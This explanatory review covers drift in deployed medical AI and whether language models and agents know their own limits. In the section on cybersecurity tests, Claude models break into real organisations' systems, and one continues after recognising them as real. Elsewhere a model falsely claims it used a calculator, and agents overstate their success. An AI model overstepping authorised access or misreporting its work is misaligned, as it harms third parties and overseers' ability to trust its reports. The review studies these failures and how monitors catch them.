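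The results leave out some of the hardest cases. The model is unreliable in the first hour, until a blood count arrives, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These were 30% of all sepsis patients in Michigan. The definition of sepsis also counts only patients for whom a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis the staff missed and the model did not flag would count as a correct negative. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions.

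As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, by Epic's count, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

### Nurses and the pandemic

The arrival of COVID-19 gives a clearer case of shift, because the patients changed within weeks while the sepsis model stayed the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

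Part of this rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced 953 alerts a day, or 14%. The further rise to 21% must have come from patients who were sicker or ill in a new way. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so we don't know whether the additional alerts were right.

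The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. The nurses could notice this shift without a statistical test, but only because it made the model send more alerts. If a new disease had instead lowered the scores of patients with sepsis, the model would have sent fewer alerts and nurses probably would not have complained.

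Slower changes are harder for staff to notice. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the news site STAT, used public patient records to train models that imitate commercial sepsis predictors. One of them, a neural network that used the same inputs as Epic's model, fell from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. This decline shows that records of this kind can change enough to make a useful predictor nearly worthless without any single dramatic event. It does not show how Epic's own model performed, because the replica had a different design.

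### What monitors catch in hospital data

A statistical monitor checks a model's inputs directly instead of relying on nurses to notice its alerts. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested such monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their classifier checked the X-rays for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. One monitor compressed each image into a short list of numbers, another used the classifier's outputs, and a third combined both. Each compared recent images with earlier ones using a two-sample test.

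When COVID-19 arrived, the classifier's AUROC stayed about the same. The combined monitor detected both the start and the end of the first wave, but late each time. Some of the delay came from the design, which compared 30-day blocks with a 30-day gap between them.

Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that performance is a poor guide to whether the data have shifted. But a hospital mostly wants to know whether a shift has harmed performance, and judging by the AUROC, this one had not. The AUROC is incomplete evidence, however, because it covers only the 14 findings the classifier was built to report and would not reflect a failure to identify a new disease. The researchers also used a program to extract the correct answers from radiologists' written reports, and such a program can make mistakes when radiologists start describing something new.

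In further tests, the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients. The combined monitor detected the change when they replaced 5% of a sample of 4,000 images with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. They could not explain the difference. Detection also depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected an added 40% of male patients, but with 500 it detected no increase in male patients. A large hospital takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. The researchers did not correct for running many tests, so a hospital that copied their method should expect some false alarms.

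Performance tracking worked better when it covered each finding separately. In one experiment, where more of the patients came from a particular hospital site, averages over all findings moved by less than three percentage points, but the scores for some individual findings changed more. A decline in detecting one disease can have little effect on the average if the scores for the other 13 findings stay steady.

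A hospital that checks a sample of cases by hand can also be misled if it never changes how it picks them. In an example from Kore and colleagues, with the numbers slightly simplified, a model raises false alarms for 8% of men and 20% of women, and 90% of the patients are men. Each month the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women and finds a false alarm rate of about 9%. If the mix reverses, so that 90% of the patients are women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the hospital's sample still shows 9%. An input monitor would give the hospital a reason to change the sample.

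Other monitors have caught shifts that did harm the model's performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that reads X-rays to help staff judge where a feeding tube lies. The paper reports that a monitor flagged switches to another manufacturer's X-ray equipment and to younger or older patients, and gave a weaker signal for a switch to another department. The model's AUROC fell in every case. The researchers introduced these switches abruptly and on purpose, which makes them easier to detect than the gradual shift that occurs when a clinic replaces its machines one by one.

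A change in the mix of patients is hardest to detect when nobody recorded the characteristic that changed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes a model that screens for eye disease in diabetics. Its developers may test it on images of varying quality, but its main users may turn out to be hospitals with poor cameras. Each image from these hospitals resembles some image in the original test, but the published accuracy no longer applies. If the records don't include camera quality, nobody can detect the shift simply by counting the images from poor cameras.

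#### Calibration and missing data

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during the study, so any change in performance came from their surroundings. None maintained its validation performance. Their calibration drifted, often before any detectable loss in their ability to rank patients by risk.

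This order of events would be dangerous for a hospital that tracks only AUROC. If every score were halved, AUROC would stay the same, but a patient with a 16% risk would score 8% and fall below a 10% alert threshold.

The decline was more closely associated with changes in how the hospital worked than with changes in its patients. Missing inputs and late data gave early signs of trouble, while measures based on outcomes weren't available until staff completed the records. For instance, a laboratory that changes its software may deliver blood results an hour later, so the model scores patients without them. Counting how often a result is missing requires no diagnosis and hardly any statistics, and is probably the easiest form of monitoring in the field. But it only detects failures that come with missing or late data. The study also covers only four anonymous systems at a single organisation,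 so it can't establish how common such failures are elsewhere.

### Who has to look

Most hospitals monitor their models much less than these studies did. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews with people who run such systems, and most of their institutions had only ad hoc monitoring methods. One informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". His centre then decided to check its models at least once a year. In radiology, monitoring often depends on informal comments from users, audits of past cases and reports of harm, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

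The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime and to report serious incidents. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor their operation. These duties apply only once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles that call for monitoring deployed models. The FDA's binding rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

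A duty to report incidents helps only if someone recognises them. When a patient dies of sepsis after a model failed to raise an alert, staff may have no reason to suspect the software, because deaths from sepsis are common. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers incident reports insufficient because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. It suggests that radiologists also read a random sample of the X-rays that an AI system has passed as normal. If one in 200 of the X-rays passed as normal contained a missed abnormality, a sample of 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

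The known cases are a poor basis for estimating how often systems fail silently, because they come mainly from places like Michigan, where researchers had the data and time to look. If a model failed in the same way at a small hospital where nobody compared its scores with outcomes, the failure would not be in the literature. Ranking systems by their number of published failures could also be misleading, since the most carefully watched systems would appear to be the worst.

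### Agents that took real systems for simulated ones

Failures of AI agents have been recorded for a much shorter time. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test required the model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that everything was simulated and the model had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments.

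All three models at first treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. They differed in what they did when signs to the contrary appeared:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, reached the same organisation in four separate runs and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of real data. In all four its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real. It continued every time, and in two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must belong to the exercise.
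- Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then talked itself out of the possibility that it was there. Harmful software that it had released ran on 15 real systems, and it used what it gained to get further into one company's network.
- An unreleased research model concluded late in its run that its target was real, and stopped without being told to.

The situation resembles concept shift because breaking into the target is right in a simulation but wrong on a live system. Anthropic notes that a realistic target is not clear evidence of either, since good simulations are also realistic. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might therefore have flagged little. The error is also the reverse of evaluation awareness, since the models mistook a live system for a test.

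A model's training data can mislead it about whether its environment is real. Mythos 5 treated the date on the systems, which was in 2026, as proof that the environment was staged, but the date was correct. Training data always end before people use the model, so the true date will often look strange to it. Here, Mythos 5 used that strangeness to dismiss the danger.

Recognizing a change of setting is of little use without a suitable response. Opus 4.7 recognized the change, as Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to do in their 2016 paper, but carried on. The research model responded as they had hoped, but only after it had already broken in. Anthropic considers the pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison, since the models had different tasks and came across different evidence.

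None of the models' doubts reached a person at the time. The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, and Anthropic found them all on 23 and 24 July, when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs. It began the search because OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to trace that activity to its own testing, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a comparison of the two disclosures by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. When Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the three organisations that the Claude models had entered, and neither had noticed anything.

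Anthropic classes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fits the false instructions and the open connection, which a network check before the tests would probably have revealed. It fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because the misconfiguration explains how the model reached a real company but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real. As with the sepsis model, a change in the setting and a fault from training were both present, and readers can't tell from the report how much each contributed.

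## Whether language models know the limits of their competence

Mythos 5 dismissed a correct date because the date was later than its training data. Few inputs are so clearly outside what a language model has seen. Anyone can look through the training pictures of a cat-or-dog classifier and confirm that none show aeroplanes. But a language model has trained on much of the public internet, so it is usually hard to tell whether its training text included a given question or a very similar one.

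Language models also have more than one training distribution. In pre-training, a model learns to predict ordinary text. In post-training, developers adjust it with much smaller collections of conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose answers a program can check. A request to transfer money between two bank accounts may resemble thousands of web pages but nothing in post-training. It would then be out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to post-training but not pre-training.

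A model may also be unable to answer a familiar kind of question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays are common on the web, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not flag the question.

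For language models, asking about competence directly is therefore more useful. A model may lack a fact, as with Kalai's birthday. It may also receive a question that nobody could answer as it stands. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. Or the task may be too hard for the model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A reasoning model from the same company, which works through problems in writing before it answers, counted correctly by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues consider distributional shift a possible cause of the miscount, but think it more likely that DeepSeek-V3 was a poor model for the task.

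### Errors without any shift

Kalai and colleagues prove that pre-training leads to false statements even if the training text contains no mistakes and later questions come from the same source. Their clearest case is a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a birthday. Let N be the number of birthday statements in the training text, and s the share of them about people whose birthday appears there only once. With a probability of at least 99%, the pre-trained model's error rate on birthdays satisfies

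error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If N is 100 million and s is 20%, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

Alan Turing used the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how often the next thing will be new. By the same reasoning, if a fifth of the statements about birthdays in a model's training text concern people mentioned only once, about a fifth of further questions about birthdays will concern people the text never mentioned. The model can only guess among 365 dates for those people.

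A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then imitate its training text badly and δ would be large. This trade-off applies only to pre-trained models. A program that looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never make such errors. Post-training could therefore, in principle, teach a model to decline whenever it lacks the answer.

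### How tuning damages calibration

Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that language models are well calibrated. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh point out in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) that this well-known finding applies only to pre-trained models. Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at one model after further tuning and found it quite miscalibrated.

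A small example shows why the two stages of training differ. Suppose a model sees many questions with the options A and B, and A is right 70% of the time. The pre-training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right option. If the model always gives A a probability of 90%, its average loss is 0.76. If it gives A 70%, its average loss is 0.61, the lowest possible, so pre-training pushes the model towards 70%.

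Now suppose developers use reinforcement learning and give one point for each right answer. A model that picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that always picks A scores 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of picking A towards 100%, although A is right only 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues make the first half of this argument in general form. They also reprint OpenAI measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards.

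Plaut and colleagues tested 14 tuned chat models on five collections of multiple-choice questions, using two wordings of the instructions, for a total of 599,396 prompts. For each answer, they recorded the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. Most models were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were not significantly better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21).

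The probabilities still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives five of the models.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. Tuning therefore distorts the information in the probabilities without erasing it.

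The signal was much weaker on WinoGrande, a collection of sentences in which the model has to work out which person or thing a missing word refers to. The models were about as accurate on these as on the other collections, but their average AUROC was only 0.579. Plaut and colleagues suspect this is because the sentences are designed to mislead.

The models could also decline to answer whenever the probability fell below a threshold, chosen using only 20 labelled questions. A right answer scored one point, declining scored zero and a wrong answer scored minus two. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. When a wrong answer scored minus one instead, GPT-4 Turbo's score barely improved, because it was right often enough that declining seldom helped.

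The 20 questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so the result doesn't show that a threshold chosen on school science would work for medicine. Multiple choice also makes the problem easier than open-ended questions would. A model asked to name a French city may split its probability between Paris and Lyon, and a low probability for each would not mean that either answer is wrong.

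### Questions that have no answer

A multiple-choice test always includes a right answer, but people often ask questions that have none. Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets and tested 20 models on them. Some questions rest on a false premise, some concern things nobody knows, and some leave out a necessary detail. A model could pass by answering "I don't know", asking for the missing detail, or pointing out the question's flaw. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions that a model passed.

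Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on one set of medical questions. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had similar average recall, although larger models usually do much better on ordinary tests.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training helps most. The researchers made some of the mathematics questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of existing problems. For example, a problem about a baker who makes 40 rolls and sells 25 would become "How many are left?" The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem.

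Letting one of the reasoning models write for longer before answering raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its recall on unanswerable ones stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working on a problem but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. This suggests that part of the failure is in how models use signs of their own uncertainty.

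Written doubts are an imperfect warning, however, because a model that doubts everything doesn't help users decide which answers to check. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted written doubts as abstentions, this also increased the number of abstentions on questions the models should have answered. This was a particular problem for a model trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

Abstention also depended on the stage of post-training. The researchers tested the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers published at each stage. Training on example conversations and on people's preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question, but abstention on questions that lacked necessary context fell sharply after the first stage. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then lowered abstention overall.

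An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall without causing many needless refusals, much as an explicit instruction to quit made agents safer. Kirichenko and colleagues consider this useful in practice but doubt that it teaches models to reason about uncertainty. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old, so these recall figures may not apply to current models.

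### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, however unlikely the guess is to be right. For example, a model that guesses a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while one that says it doesn't know earns nothing.

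Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, and the second guesses and gets four of them right.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, the model that makes 36 false statements ranks above the one that makes none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an honest "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer with invented details.

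They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. The rule has the same logic as Chow's rule for passing cases to a person, with the penalty representing how bad an error is.

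They think adding a few special tests for false statements would not be enough, because developers would still compete on the main tests. They want the new scoring used in those tests, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model can fix real software faults.

The Tülu 3 results fit this argument, since abstention fell when training began to reward right answers. But the argument is about incentives and doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from public tests. Developers can reward "I don't know" in their own training even if public tests don't.

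Like Chow's rule, the new scoring helps only if a model's confidence is roughly correct. Penalties in training might teach a model to be more careful with a kind of question on which it was overconfident, but they would not show whether it will be careful with a new kind.

### When a familiar name prevents a refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions and declines others. They divided its internal activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and traced how these features affected one another.

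When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball".

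The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they switched on the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, and in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined without intervention when asked about a less famous researcher.

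This mechanism seems to respond mainly to whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the particular fact. It therefore has much the same weakness as an OOD detector that accepts a familiar-looking input the classifier will get wrong. False answers are probably most common about people and subjects the model has seen often enough to recognise but not to know in detail.

A model may also attempt tasks it can't do. When the researchers asked the same model for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. They found no sign of a real calculation inside the network, though their method could have missed one.

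Other researchers found familiarity features in a different model before its chat training, and these features also affected whether the chat version refused to answer. This suggests that chat training uses a distinction the model has already learned. The explanation is incomplete, though. The Anthropic researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal strength to see an effect, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make their model decline the question about Jordan.

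### Agents that predict their own success

An agent working on a long task has to judge whether it can complete dozens of steps, many of which depend on what it finds along the way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) first tests a simpler case, in which models estimated their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

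Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, except in the Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they went along.

Agents can also badly misjudge work they have already finished. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model from Google estimated its success rate at 77% after completing its tasks, when the true rate was 22%. If a company earned €1 for each success and lost €1 for each failure, it would gain an average of 54 cents per task by the agent's estimate but actually lose 56 cents.

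Agents tended to be best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in the finished work rather than just judge whether it was right. This reduced their overconfidence but did not eliminate it, and the paper advises against treating the improvement as a reason to remove human oversight.

Developers would prefer a warning while they can still stop the work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents on long research tasks, in which they search for information and follow leads that they often abandon. Measures of uncertainty early in a task did not predict failure. An agent's stated confidence became much more useful after its last change of direction, but nobody can be sure during the task that a change will be the last. An agent might be confident in a line of research that it later abandons.

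Much of an agent's apparent foresight may also come from recognising difficult tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) separates this from recognising that a particular attempt is going wrong. It tested the 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on simulated household tasks, where they completed 20.1% and 36.9% of their attempts respectively. The table gives the AUROC for predicting success from the confidence an agent reported at each step. The third row uses the number of steps taken so far instead.

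| Comparison | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Between different tasks | 0.884 | 0.741 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.651 | 0.653 |
| Between attempts at the same task, using only the step count | 0.750 | 0.683 |
| Between attempts at the same task, at the same step count | 0.633 | 0.616 |

The agents were fairly good at telling tasks apart but much worse at telling failing attempts from successful ones. A step count did better at the second, probably because failing attempts tend to run longer. Similarly, a clock did better than sophisticated detectors in CoinRun and the maze game. The agents' confidence still beat chance among attempts that had run equally long (last row), so it contained some information that the step count did not.

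A confidence estimate that mainly reflects the difficulty of the task can help a company decide which jobs to give an agent, but it is much less useful for deciding when to interrupt a job that has started. The models tested were small and worked in simulated homes, so the result may not hold for the strongest agents.

### Learned checks on unfamiliar data

If an agent's estimate of its own work is unreliable, developers can have a second model check the work. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned that a learned checker may fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the system it protects. Developers now widely use such checkers to evaluate models and monitor them in deployment.

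The scores in *AbstentionBench* depend on a small language model that classified each answer as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched people's on 88% of a sample of answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

Suppose this judge were right 88% of the time about both abstentions and ordinary answers. It would measure a true recall of 80% as 73%, and a true recall of 20% as 27%, so differences between models would look smaller than they are. But if it misclassified cautious answers from reasoning models more often than those from other models, its results would overstate the harm done by reasoning training. The judge outputs only "yes" or "no", so people would have to label a sample of the reasoning models' answers as well to detect this error.

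Other monitors use a model's inputs or internal activity. Li and colleagues found that detectors for image classifiers often miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, and these monitors have the same weakness.

Shaheen and Mendelson built a monitor for out-of-scope requests. When requests fell into a few broad topics, it performed about as well as a strong existing method, which compares the model with a copy tuned on the permitted requests. It did much worse on narrow types of request, probably because the smaller model's features were too coarse to tell them apart.

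A monitor of this kind could therefore accept exactly the requests that the model confuses. A monitor that uses a separate network, or a simple rule such as a spending limit, is less likely to share the model's mistakes, though it will make others.

### Does self-knowledge grow with scale?

This evidence could mean that models learn their own limits as they become more capable. The strongest support comes from Plaut and colleagues, who found that more accurate models were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that, with the right prompt, larger models give better calibrated estimates of whether they are right. The improvement within the Claude family also supports this reading.

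On a more pessimistic reading, models can judge their competence accurately only on questions like those in their training. Multiple-choice questions are a standard form of test, and developers have had good reason to train models on similar ones. Larger models did hardly better than small ones on unanswerable questions, and in most model families, larger models were no better at predicting success at programming tasks.

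The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different abilities. Part of the trend in multiple choice is also expected. A model that guesses on nearly every question has little knowledge for its probabilities to reflect, so its AUROC will be near 0.5. As it learns more answers, its probabilities can better separate right answers from wrong ones. Among the 12 openly available models, AUROC correlated less strongly with size (0.58) than with accuracy, which suggests that larger models do better mainly because they know more answers.

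The pessimistic reading fits the present evidence better, but it is hard to test. Nobody can say precisely what a model's training covered, so one could explain any failure as a gap in that training. A fair test would leave one kind of unanswerable question out of post-training for models of several sizes and check whether the larger models recognised it anyway.

The Tülu 3 results come close to such a test. Questions with missing context were the only kind on which the model did not learn to abstain, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that its post-training data contained few of them. They report consistent results for a version with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times as large as the first. This is evidence that greater size did not make up for the missing examples, but it comes from one family of models, and the researchers inferred the gap in the data rather than creating it.
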